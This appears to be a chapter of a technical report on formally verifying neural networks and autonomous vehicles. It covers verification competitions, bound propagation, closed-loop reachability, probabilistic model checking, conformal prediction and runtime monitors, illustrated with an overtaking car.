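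Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the exact problem is NP-complete, because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles such as 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be zero rules out the values in between. An input that makes all such expressions zero solves the puzzle. A program that quickly settled every question about every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, along with thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

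This is a result about the worst case. Proofs can still be fast for the networks that engineers actually build.

### Bounds first, then splits

Take a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂).

Suppose y must never exceed 2.5. The simplest way to check this is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for every unit. Both totals lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs between 0 and 2, and the computed range for y is 0 to 4. This range is sound but too loose to prove the property. The true range is 0 to 2, because the two units are never on together, but interval arithmetic doesn't track this. Splitting the problem into two cases by the sign of x₁ + x₂ gives the true range, because in each case one unit is off and the other outputs at most 2.

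Linear relaxation keeps the connection without a split. If a unit's total z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

Here l is −2 and u is 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. The upper bounds of the two units are (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and −(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1. When the program adds them, the inputs cancel, giving an upper bound of exactly 2. The lower bound depends on α. Using the same α for both units gives 0, but setting α to 1 for one unit and 0 for the other gives −2. In a deep network, the program carries such linear bounds through the layers, a method called bound propagation.

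Linear bounds are not always enough. If the output is y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the true maximum is still 2, but the upper lines add up to x₁ + 2, which can be as large as 3. To prove that y stays below 2.5, the program has to split:

- Where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, only the other unit can be on, and its upper line gives y ≤ 2.
- Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the bound is still 3, so the program splits again on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If that is positive, y = 2x₁. If it is negative, y = x₁ + x₂. Neither exceeds 2.

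The proof needs three cases instead of the four possible patterns. This method, called branch and bound, computes a bound, stops if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits the problem and repeats on each part. Between splits, tools search for a real counterexample. Good bounds can rule out huge numbers of patterns at once, but in the worst case the program still has to check them all.

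α,β-CROWN, a tool from a team led by the University of Illinois, combines these ideas. It optimises the slopes α, and it uses further numbers β to bring the conditions from the splits into the bounds. Graphics processors compute the bounds for many cases in parallel. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, observe that the best tools are converging on this combination of bound propagation and branch and bound.

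### What the tools solve, and when they are wrong

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The benchmarks contain 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The average time limit in a benchmark ranges from 20 seconds to an hour. The smallest networks have a few hundred parameters, and the largest, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million.

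α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. Second place in 2026 went to vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. A basic tool called SuperSimple, which looks for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits, came ninth.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 instances in the main track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. The same 16 benchmarks had about 2,700 instances in 2026, so if their sizes hardly changed, α,β-CROWN solved roughly 95 per cent. That percentage makes the field look more capable than it is, because about 1,080 of the instances concern sentence classifiers with only 4,000 parameters, and the main track did not yet include VGG16, the object detector or the two image classifiers that use the transformer design, on which large language models are based.

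Unsound results are more serious than unsolved ones, because a false proof could put a dangerous network on the road. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Under the strictest rule, Kaulen and colleagues counted 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Of these, 55 came from SobolBox, a tool that samples the network and comes with no claim that its proofs are sound, five from NeuralSAT and two from CORA.

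When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the property's limits by no more than a millionth, the total number of errors rose to 495, of which SobolBox made 437. Each additional error was a claimed proof contradicted by a newly accepted counterexample. α,β-CROWN had no errors under either rule. The organisers had relaxed the rule because different hardware can round arithmetic differently, so the same input could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the network when it runs on a particular chip.

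For 2026, Ladner and colleagues standardized the software that checks counterexamples and stopped allowing tolerance on inputs. A counterexample whose output misses its limit by at most 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. They acknowledge that these rules make borderline results repeatable but do not settle which answer is mathematically right.

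Tools can also return the same wrong answer, so two of the benchmarks test whether the verifiers are correct. One encodes 100 logic puzzles of the kind described above, half of them solvable, so the organisers know every answer in advance. The other, SoundnessBench, contains only properties with counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find, so any tool that reports a proof probably has a bug.

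### Beyond the collision-avoidance networks

The standard benchmark is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, such as a strong left turn or no turn at all, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One property to verify is that the system never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed.

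ACAS Xu has ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 instances. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025 each instance had a time limit of 116 seconds. ACAS Xu has since become teaching material. MathWorks uses it in *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a worked example for a commercial toolbox.

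VGG16 has more than 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but the properties being verified have become narrower as the networks have grown. The ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of positions and speeds, and a pilot would understand them. The properties for VGG16 concern small changes to individual photographs, in some cases a single pixel out of about 50,000. Such a proof covers a tiny part of the network's possible inputs.

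Other benchmarks build harder problems from familiar networks. Relusplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes, by increasing the number of units that can be either on or off. Two new versions of ACAS Xu in 2026 use a file format that supports properties involving several networks or several runs of the same network.

### When the output comes back as input

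A turn advisory changes where the aircraft will be when the network next runs, so proofs about single decisions do not show that a long series of them avoids a collision. To show that, a tool has to find the set of possible outputs from the network, use the equations of motion to compute the next set of states, and feed those states back into the network.

Any looseness in one step enlarges the input to the next. Suppose an automated car follows another, and the gap between them is wrong by e metres, where e starts between −1 and 1. At every step a network N computes a correction and the car makes half of it:

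new e = e − N(e)/2.

Suppose the trained network is N(e) = ReLU(e) − ReLU(−e), which equals e. The error then halves at every step and is at most a millimetre after ten steps. Interval arithmetic keeps only the ranges of e and N(e), both −1 to 1, so it includes the impossible case in which e is 1 and N(e) is −1. The computed range of the error therefore grows by half at every step and reaches 58 metres in either direction after ten steps.

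Linear bounds preserve part of the link between error and correction. If the size of e is at most r, they keep N(e) within r/2 of e, so the new error is at most 0.75r. After ten steps the bound is 5.6 centimetres, which is 58 times the true value. But the bound shrinks with every step, and that is enough to prove that the car settles down. Tools for this problem therefore try to keep the formulas that link outputs to inputs, either as linear bounds combined with polynomials or as a more flexible kind of zonotope.

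ARCH-COMP has a separate category for such systems. The category's 2026 report, by Sasaki, Althoff and colleagues, gives results for four tools and 12 benchmarks. Some results of the three tools that attempted most of the problems are below, with times in seconds.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance when the car ahead slows down | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
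| Drone climbs to a set height | 33 | 3,466 | not proved |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 | 135 | not proved |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, training for robustness | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | not proved | 67 | 825 |
| Spacecraft docks within a speed limit | not proved | no entry | not proved |

The car-following problem is the most similar to overtaking. The car ahead starts roughly 80 to 100 metres away and slows down. For the next five seconds, the automated car must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that the controller, a small network with five layers of 20 units, maintains this gap.

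None of the controllers in the competition has more than about a thousand units or five hidden layers. Network size is often not the main difficulty. CROWN-Reach proved the drone safe only after dividing its starting states into 1,024 parts, and JuliaReach proved it safe only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower. In another problem, a controller balances a pole on a cart for 10 seconds and acts every 0.02 seconds, so the tool has to work through the control loop 500 times. Only CORA succeeded, after cutting each starting range to 40 per cent of its width.

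For the docking spacecraft, simulations stayed well behaved, but the reachable set computed by CORA grew uncontrollably. Sasaki, Althoff and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety condition, which makes the permitted speed depend on the distance to the other spacecraft. The equations of motion and the controller are comparatively simple.

The robot results show that engineers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. The robot's two networks have the same structure, but the developers trained one on sets of nearby states instead of single points, and CORA verified that network about 180 times faster. Such training is probably a better way to scale to larger controllers than faster verification alone, provided the controllers still perform well.

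The tools also found faulty controllers. One benchmark tests a relative of ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. An aircraft descends towards another about 130 feet below, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, they stay far enough apart at an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second but not at 25.5. If the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice, they get too close even at 22.5. Whether the same networks are safe therefore depends on an assumption about the pilot.

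The fourth tool, immrax, models a controller as reacting continuously, although the benchmark controllers act only at fixed intervals. As a result, immrax found a violation for a single pendulum where the other three tools had a proof. These results do not contradict each other because they are for different timing models.

Progress in this category has been uneven. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* recorded speed-ups of up to ten times among returning tools in 2024. In 2026, the tools produced almost the same proofs, violations and unknowns on the same 12 problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. One year with little change is weak evidence of a limit, but the competition's controllers remain far smaller than the networks that process camera images.

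### What a proof about a camera network covers

Researchers discovered early on that changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice could make a good classifier mislabel it. Verification researchers turned robustness to such changes into a property that a program can check. For a photograph p and a small number ε, every image whose pixel values each differ from those of p by at most ε must receive the same label as p.

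This is called local robustness. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, it covers 3,072 inputs, and a typical ε is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. A proof shows that the network's answer is stable near one photograph, but not that the answer is right elsewhere or that the network will recognise an oncoming car in a new photograph. The two transformer classifiers in VNN-COMP label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, yet tools can try to prove their answers stable around selected images.

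One network in a traffic-sign benchmark recognised 96 per cent of German signs in a standard test but only 82 per cent of the Chinese signs that had a German counterpart. The robustness properties for that network concern pixel changes around three German images, so proving all of them would not reveal the drop. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop organised by Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania, similarly argues that small pixel changes are an artificial threat and that the practical ones are rain, fog and alterations to the scene.

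Some benchmarks use physical changes instead of arbitrary pixel changes. MetaRoom covers camera movements in an indoor scene, which matter more to a robot. However, these movements are as small as ten micrometres, which a car travelling at 25 metres per second covers in 0.4 microseconds. Another benchmark runs a simplified version of the object detector YOLO on images of 52 by 52 pixels. It requires at least one of the detector's boxes to keep identifying the same object when the pixels change slightly. This is closer to what a car needs than a single label for the whole image, but it still covers only slight changes to a known image.

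A more ambitious approach adds a generator, a network that produces images from a few numbers. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the generator turns a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings into a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verification tool treats the two networks as one, with five inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and checks that the estimate stays close to the original distance. This check resembles the perception contract from the previous section, which guaranteed an error of at most 5 metres.

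The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it will not cover low sun or dirty lenses if the generator's training data contained neither. The network that estimates the distance was trained alongside the generator and is not the perception component of an actual car. A related benchmark attaches a generator to the controller of a taxiing aircraft and checks how closely a set of linear formulas matches the combined network. If they match closely, the formulas can replace the camera and controller in a closed-loop proof, again only for images that the generator can produce.

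*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes the use of some of these methods on a physical robot, an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow a pipe or cable. Engineers verified parts of the closed loop and the networks that divide sonar images into regions. They relied on simulation and on monitoring during operation for much of the rest, so there is no single proof that the vehicle follows the pipe safely.

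*Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on what an image means, because such properties usually have no mathematical form. Faster tools will not solve this problem. To prove that a network detects every oncoming car within 260 metres, a verifier would need a mathematical definition of all the images that contain such a car.

Both problems, size and meaning, are much worse for today's largest AI models. The largest openly published language models have at least a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG16. They are transformers, and the two transformer classifiers in VNN-COMP have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The image-generator benchmark also includes transformers, but none of its networks has more than 68 million parameters. For language, the competition leaves the large model out of the proof.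 A large model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden units decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The tool checks that the classifier gives the right answer throughout a box containing the numbers for several rewordings of the sentence. The proof does not show that every rewording lands in the box, or that the large model then answers truthfully.

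No result in these competitions comes close to proving how a model of that size behaves in general. A car maker can realistically aim to verify a controller with a few hundred units and a handful of physical inputs. Current methods can prove that a large camera network's output is stable around selected images, but the maker needs other evidence that the network recognises what is on the road.

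## Uncertainty that can be given as probabilities

Such evidence includes how often the network misses an oncoming car. If it misses one in 200, nobody can prove that the automated car A never pulls out in front of the oncoming car C. Engineers may still be able to prove that A does so rarely enough, but they have to include probabilities in both the model and the property.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

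Suppose glare hides some oncoming cars from the camera at random. Engineers can measure how often this happens, but measuring it doesn't make it rarer. This chance variation is aleatoric uncertainty. Now suppose the camera missed one car in a test with 400 cars. Its true miss rate could plausibly be one in 1,000 or one in 100. The engineers' doubt about the rate is epistemic uncertainty, which more tests would reduce.

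The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. Once engineers include the angle of the sun, they can predict some misses that had looked random. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) treats changeable weather as aleatoric in itself, but as epistemic if engineers have modelled it badly or tested too little in it.

The survey covers 186 studies, mostly from journals on software engineering and industrial computing. It assigns 48 studies to aleatoric uncertainty, 53 to uncertainty about models (which it equates with epistemic uncertainty) and 53 to uncertainty about the environment. The largest group, with 89 studies, concerns doubt about whether a system meets its safety goals and requirements. A study can belong to several groups, and some counts differ slightly between parts of the survey. The counts reflect what researchers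 write about, which may not be what causes accidents.

### Markov chains and decision processes

A Markov chain is a finite set of states with a starting state and, for every pair of states s and s′, a probability P(s, s′) that a system in s moves to s′ in the next step. For each state, the probabilities of moving to another state or staying put add up to 1. The next state depends only on the current one.

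A Markov decision process adds actions. Each state has one or more available actions, and each action has its own transition probabilities, P(s, a, s′). Actions represent choices that have no known probability, such as what A's software or another driver will do. A strategy is a rule for picking actions.

The property "the probability of a collision is at most p" becomes

P≤p [F crash]

where F again means "eventually". A Markov chain satisfies the formula if the behaviours that include a crash have a total probability of at most p. A decision process has to satisfy it under every strategy, so the tool looks for the strategy with the highest probability of a crash.

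For example, car A may be driving behind a slower car B and checking the oncoming lane until it can overtake. Each time A checks, the lane is clear with probability 0.5, in which case A passes B safely. Otherwise, an oncoming car C is too close. A stays behind B and checks again if it detects C, but pulls out and crashes if it doesn't. A's software can use the camera alone, which misses C with probability 0.01, or add a second detection method such as radar, which reduces that probability to 0.0005. The model has three states: behind, passed and crash.

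Value iteration finds the highest probability of a crash. It gives every state s a value V(s), which is 1 for a crash and starts at 0 everywhere else. It then repeats the step

new V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

in which the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Let x be the value of "behind". With the camera alone, A crashes with probability 0.5 × 0.01 and is still behind B with probability 0.5 × 0.99. The step becomes

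new x = max(0.005 + 0.495x, 0.00025 + 0.49975x).

The first expression, for the camera alone, is always larger. The values of x are 0.005, 0.0075, 0.0087 and so on, approaching 0.0099. If the tool takes the minimum instead of the maximum, x approaches 0.0005, and the tool finds the safest strategy, which is always to make the second check.

The values approach the answer from below, so stopping early underestimates it. After three steps, x is 0.0087, and a tool that stopped there might wrongly report that the probability of a crash is at most 0.009. A sound tool also needs an upper bound, which it can get in this example by running the same calculation again with x starting at 1. After ten steps, the two calculations show that the answer lies between 0.0098 and 0.0108.

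### When engineers know only bounds

A miss rate of exactly 0.01 is an estimate from data and may be wrong. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024) warn in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* that the best strategy is usually highly sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Interval models replace each probability with a range, and the tool computes the worst case the ranges allow.

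Suppose the camera misses C with a probability between 0.001 and 0.01, and C is too close between 40 and 60 per cent of the times A looks. If A uses only the camera, the next state is a crash with probability 0.0004 to 0.006, "behind" with probability 0.396 to 0.5994, and "passed" with probability 0.4 to 0.6. Robust value iteration finds the worst combination at each step:

1. It gives each next state its lowest probability. These add up to 0.7964, which leaves 0.2036 to distribute.
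2. It gives as much of the remainder as possible to the state with the highest value, the crash. This raises the probability of a crash to 0.006 and leaves 0.198.
3. It goes on to the state with the next highest value, "behind", which can take everything that is left and ends up with 0.594. "Passed" keeps its minimum of 0.4.

The new value of x is therefore 0.006 + 0.594x, and repeating the step converges to 0.0148. Distributing the remainder in the opposite order gives the best case, about 0.0007.

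The model therefore provably meets a requirement of at most 0.02 and provably violates one of at most 0.0005. Whether it meets a requirement of at most 0.01 remains undecided until the engineers have better data. The ranges cover only events in the model, so they include no probability for a tractor that nobody modelled.

Interval models can also be too pessimistic. If A uses the same camera in several states, the tool may use a different miss rate for each state, although the camera has only one.

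### Two checks that may fail together

The second check seems to be a simple way to make overtaking much safer. Suppose it misses C with probability 0.01 to 0.05, while the camera's miss rate is still 0.001 to 0.01. If the misses are independent, engineers can multiply these probabilities to get a probability between 0.00001 and 0.0005 that both checks fail in a manoeuvre that begins with C too close.

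The probability of at least one crash in n such manoeuvres is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of a crash in one. Over 1,000 manoeuvres, this probability is between about 1 and 39 per cent. The range is wide, but it is at least consistent with the car being safe.

Without independence, the two miss rates give only a wide range for the probability that both checks fail. The checks cannot both fail more often than the better one does, so the upper bound per manoeuvre is 0.01, 20 times the earlier figure. The lower bound is zero, because the second check might catch every car that the camera misses. At the upper bound, the probability of a crash in 1,000 manoeuvres is 99.996 per cent, assuming that one manoeuvre does not affect the next.

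The upper bound is reached if the camera misses cars only in dense fog and the second check fails in the same fog. A less extreme case is more likely. Suppose 1 per cent of manoeuvres take place in fog, where each check misses half of all oncoming cars. In clear weather, the camera misses 0.5 per cent and the second check 4.5 per cent. The overall miss rates are still about 0.01 and 0.05, but both checks now fail together with probability 0.0027, more than five times the figure for independent misses. Over 90 per cent of these joint failures happen in fog.

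Aircraft designers have long dealt with failures that share a cause. Pinto gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose main flight control system uses different processors, programming languages and compilers for the same function, so that one fault is unlikely to affect every copy. Different designs help less when the shared cause is outside the machine, such as fog, which affects both a camera and a laser scanner even though they have little hardware in common.

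The better solution is to include the weather in the model's state. The misses then only have to be independent within each kind of weather, which is easier to believe. But adding the weather makes state explosion worse, and engineers have to test both checks together in fog, where data is scarce.

### Estimating a probability by simulation

Value iteration needs the whole model in memory. Statistical model checking instead simulates the system many times and counts how many runs violate the property. If the runs are independent, the measured frequency is within ε of the true probability, with confidence of at least 1 − δ, as long as the number of runs n satisfies

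n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05), the tool needs 18,445 runs. The formula does not include the number of states, so the same number of runs is enough for a model with three states or with trillions.

The method needs many more runs when the event is rare. An error of 0.01 is useless for measuring a probability of 0.0005. Reducing the error ε to 0.0001 increases the number of runs n to about 184 million, because n grows with the square of 1/ε.

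Importance splitting reduces the computation this takes. The tool saves the runs that have come closest to a failure and continues several copies of each. In the comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues, the tools FIG and modes did well with splitting on models of queues. For fault trees, which break an accident down into combinations of component failures, both tools worked best with plain simulation. On one test problem with a reference probability of 0.00001, four tools gave estimates between 0.0000089 and 0.000011 under the longest time limit, so simulation can estimate the probability of fairly rare events in models of this kind.

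Simulation also needs a rule for every choice that has no probability. To simulate the decision process above, the tool has to fix in advance a strategy for when A uses the second check, and the result applies only to that strategy. Finding the worst strategy by simulation is much harder than measuring the risk of a given one.

The formula also covers only the error from the limited number of runs. If the simulator doesn't match real driving, more runs can give a precise but inaccurate estimate. Khan and colleagues describe a study by Biagiola and colleagues in which different simulators could produce different results for the same driving test.

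A limit on the probability of one event is sometimes too simple a requirement. Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2022), in *EvTL*, give the example of a hydrogen explosion in a nuclear plant. The probability that the reactor building fails depends on two distributions, one for the pressure of the explosion and one for the pressure the building can withstand. Their logic lets engineers write requirements about whole distributions, and a program estimates from simulations how far the system is from meeting them. They demonstrated it on a laboratory experiment with three water tanks, a much simpler system than road traffic.

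### Error bounds from recorded data

Conformal prediction uses a neural network's past errors to bound its next error. It does not require a model of the road or any knowledge of how the network works.

Suppose engineers have recorded 99 encounters with oncoming cars and compared the camera's estimate of the distance with the true distance in each. They sort the 99 errors by size and take the 95th smallest, say 8 metres. If the error in the next encounter arises in the same way as the recorded ones, it is at most 8 metres with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This is because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order from smallest to largest, and in 95 of them it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error.

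For n recorded errors and a permitted failure probability δ, the engineers sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the bound. For δ = 0.0005 they need at least 1,999 encounters, and with exactly that many the bound is the largest recorded error.

Exchangeability makes precise the condition that all the errors come about in the same way. It requires every ordering of the old and new errors to be equally likely. Recordings from summer are not exchangeable with an encounter in winter. Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable with frames from a new encounter either, since 99 frames of one passing car contain little more information than one. A new planner can also break the condition, because it may bring A into situations that the old planner avoided.

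Even when the condition holds, the 95 per cent guarantee is an average over all encounters. If one encounter in a hundred takes place in fog, the error can exceed 8 metres in every foggy encounter without breaking the guarantee, as long as it stays within 8 metres in 96 per cent of the others. The planner's contract from earlier assumed an error of at most 8 metres, and that assumption would then always be false in fog.

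Some researchers apply conformal prediction to the safety property instead of the distance. Khan and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues combine conformal prediction with predicted paths to warn of violations when a learned component receives unfamiliar inputs. Exchangeability is most doubtful for such inputs, so Lin and colleagues add gradual learning from new data.

### Three million hours without an accident

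The most direct evidence about a car's accident rate comes from driving it. The figure of three million accident-free hours for Leahy and colleagues' target, fewer than one accident per million hours, comes from a short calculation. At a constant accident rate λ, the probability of having no accident in t hours is e^(−λt). For 95 per cent confidence, the test has to be so long that a car with exactly the permitted rate would pass it at most 5 per cent of the time:

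e^(−λt) ≤ 0.05, so t ≥ ln(20)/λ.

If λ is one accident per million hours, the required test time t is 2,995,732 hours with no accidents. If one accident happens during the test, t rises to about 4.7 million hours.

A car that is safer than required can easily fail this test. A car with half the permitted accident rate has only a 22 per cent chance of driving three million hours without an accident. Even a car with a tenth of the permitted rate fails about one time in four. The maker therefore needs either a car that is far safer than the requirement or a much longer test.

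Pinto puts the probability that a commercial aircraft loses control at one in a billion per flight hour. Confirming that figure with the same kind of test would take three billion hours. Aircraft engineers instead measure how often individual components fail and use a fault tree to calculate the probability of an accident. This method requires failure statistics for every basic event in the tree, and multiplying the probabilities also requires the events to be independent. For a car's camera and radar in fog, those statistics may not be available, and the failures may not be independent.

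### Choosing which component to test

Testing components separately is still much cheaper than driving for three million hours, and engineers can save more by testing the right ones. Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction*, present a tool called VERACITY that decides how to divide the tests. It works on Markov chains with some unknown probabilities:

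1. VERACITY derives a formula for the property, such as the probability of a crash, in terms of the unknown probabilities.
2. From the test results so far, it computes a confidence interval for each unknown probability and then one for the property.
3. If the required limit lies outside the property's interval, VERACITY reports that the system meets or violates the requirement. Otherwise it plans another round of tests and returns to the second step.

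In each round, VERACITY runs more tests on a component if those tests cost less and if the formula is more sensitive to the component's probability. For two independent checks with miss rates c and r, the formula is c × r, so its sensitivity to each rate equals the other rate. If the current estimates are 0.005 for the camera and 0.03 for the second check, and both cost the same to test, VERACITY spends six-sevenths of the next round's budget on the camera.

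Alasmari and colleagues tried VERACITY on a system that monitors patients at home and uses medical analysis, pharmacy and alarm services. In one example, the tool confirmed all three requirements at a testing cost of 55,000 units. Dividing the budget equally among the services raised the testing cost to 125,000 units.

They then generated 33 scenarios with random success rates and requirements. VERACITY was cheaper than equal division in 70 per cent of them at 90 per cent confidence, and in 85 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. In 30 scenarios for an online shop, the figures were 80 and 70 per cent. Equal division was cheaper in a few scenarios, usually by a small margin. When the true probability is very close to the limit, any method may use up its budget without reaching a verdict.

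These are good results for software services, but random number generators produced all the test outcomes. VERACITY also relies on testing each component separately. For the overtaking car, separate tests can measure the miss rates of the camera and the second check to any precision, but they can't show whether both miss the same cars. In the fog example, the calculated crash probability would still be about a fifth of its true value.

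### What the tools can handle

The 2023 comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues covered 19 tools. In one part, three toolsets had 30 minutes per model to build the complete state spaces of 229 models, on a computer with 16 cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. At least one toolset succeeded for 204 models, and Storm, a general-purpose probabilistic model checker, succeeded for 202. An experimental version of another tool, Momba, ran about nine times faster on average when it used several cores at once.

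The overtaking example is still too large for this approach. Its 7.4 trillion states need at least 43 bits each, so they alone would take up 40 terabytes, more than 300 times the memory of that computer. The probabilities of moving between them would take up more.

Symbolic methods can handle larger models if the structure is regular. In *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy*, by Jansen, Kochenderfer and colleagues, Clemens Dubslaff summarizes how he used binary decision diagrams to check the reliability of more than 10¹⁰ variants of an aircraft's velocity controller in less than two hours on a standard computer. The variants differ only in which components are redundant, so much of their structure could be merged in the diagrams, but traffic is much less regular.

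Tools for interval models were less mature in 2023. PRISM, a widely used model checker, was the only tool entered in that category, and the organisers ran no performance tests. PRISM handled intervals in Markov chains and Markov decision processes, but the organisers still wanted better efficiency, as well as support for other kinds of uncertainty and for systems that cannot fully observe their own state.

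A car with imperfect sensors is such a system. The model above includes whether C is really too close, but A has only its sensor readings. In a partially observable Markov decision process, strategies can use only the observations, and good ones need to remember past observations. If the camera detected C two seconds ago but does not detect it now, C is probably still there. The 2023 comparison tested tools for these models on only three problems.

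Research on uncertainty and research on formal proof also overlap only partly. Of the 186 studies in the survey by Khan and colleagues, 40 use probabilistic models to handle uncertainty, 34 use formal verification or logic, and only 14 do both.

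## Uncertainty about whether the model is right

A correct proof does not prevent a crash caused by something engineers left out of the model. The overtaking proof assumes that the slower car B stays at 15 metres per second, which is reasonable because Rule 168 of the Highway Code tells drivers to hold a steady speed while someone overtakes them. But if B's driver speeds up by 1 metre per second every second from the moment the automated car A pulls out, then after 5.2 seconds A is only 8.5 metres ahead of B instead of the required 20, and it meets the oncoming car C. If C is travelling at 25 metres per second and A sticks to its plan, any acceleration by B above about 0.15 metres per second squared causes a crash. That adds less than 2 miles per hour to B's speed, which B's driver might not notice.

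The proof contains no logical mistake, and such mistakes are becoming less likely. *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (Creighton, 2018), an interview with André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the results of his theorem prover KeYmaera X depend on about 2,000 lines of its code, compared with 66,000 in its predecessor. But a proof from a more reliable prover can still rest on a false assumption.

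### How models go wrong

Leahy and colleagues say unforeseen events are especially likely when people use the system somewhere its designers didn't intend, when the surroundings change over time, or when the system itself changes those surroundings. A model based on British traffic may not fit another country. Even in Britain, it may stop fitting as electric cars, which accelerate quickly, replace older ones. And if automated cars always drop back when the other driver speeds up, some drivers may learn to speed up.

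Fisher argues that all probabilistic models of real surroundings are wrong, often very wrong, and that nobody knows by how much. With two checks for oncoming traffic, the model in the previous section gave a crash probability of about 0.0005 per overtaking, but it left out the possibility that the other driver speeds up while A is passing. If one driver in 100 does this, and a tenth of those cases end in a crash, the added risk is 0.001, twice the calculated risk. Interval models would also leave out this possibility.

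Fisher adds that small errors in the model can have huge effects when the system uses complex feedback control, such as a controller trained by trial and error. He therefore calls the evidence from such models weak. That is fair for an absolute figure like 0.0005, but a comparison between two designs can be more reliable. For example, the second check makes A less likely to miss an oncoming car whether or not B's driver speeds up.

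### Checking the model while the car drives

If engineers can't be sure in advance that the model fits, the car can check as it drives, using a runtime monitor, a program that checks a specification on the running system. Engineers who write a monitor by hand might check the wrong thing. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) start from the premise that every model deviates from the real world, and they derive the monitor from the verified model.

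Engineers could first allow B's driver to vary speed, and assume only that B never exceeds 15.3 metres per second. A then needs at most 5.16 seconds and 258 of the 260 metres available. The condition that keeps A safe, labelled J here, is now q > 5.16r, where, as before, q is the distance between A and C, and r is the number of metres A still has to gain on B.

The method then has three steps:

1. Engineers describe one control cycle as a small program α. For at most 0.1 seconds, A drives at 25 metres per second, B at anything up to 15.3 and C at anything up to 25.
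2. They prove J → [α] J, where [α] means "after every run of α". If J is true before a cycle, it is still true afterwards.
3. The prover derives a test for whether the model allows what the sensors have just measured.

Let x stand for all the measurements at the start of the cycle and x⁺ for those at the end. The test begins as the formula ⟨α⟩ (x = x⁺), where ⟨α⟩ means "after some run of α". A car cannot try out every run of a program while it is overtaking, so the prover replaces the motion with its solution and the unknown speeds with the distances they allow. Only arithmetic remains. If the cycle lasted t seconds, the conditions are:

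- t ≤ 0.1
- x_A⁺ − x_A = 25t
- 0 ≤ x_B⁺ − x_B ≤ 15.3t
- 0 ≤ x_C − x_C⁺ ≤ 25t

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that this derivation is automatic and comes with a proof that the conditions hold exactly when the model allows the change. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains that when the monitor passes, the measured change matches a run of α. The proof covers every run of α, so if J was true at the start of the cycle, it is true at the end, and the same argument applies to the next cycle.

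This result is much stronger than an ordinary alarm's, but it applies only to the cycle that has just ended, and B's driver may accelerate in the next one.

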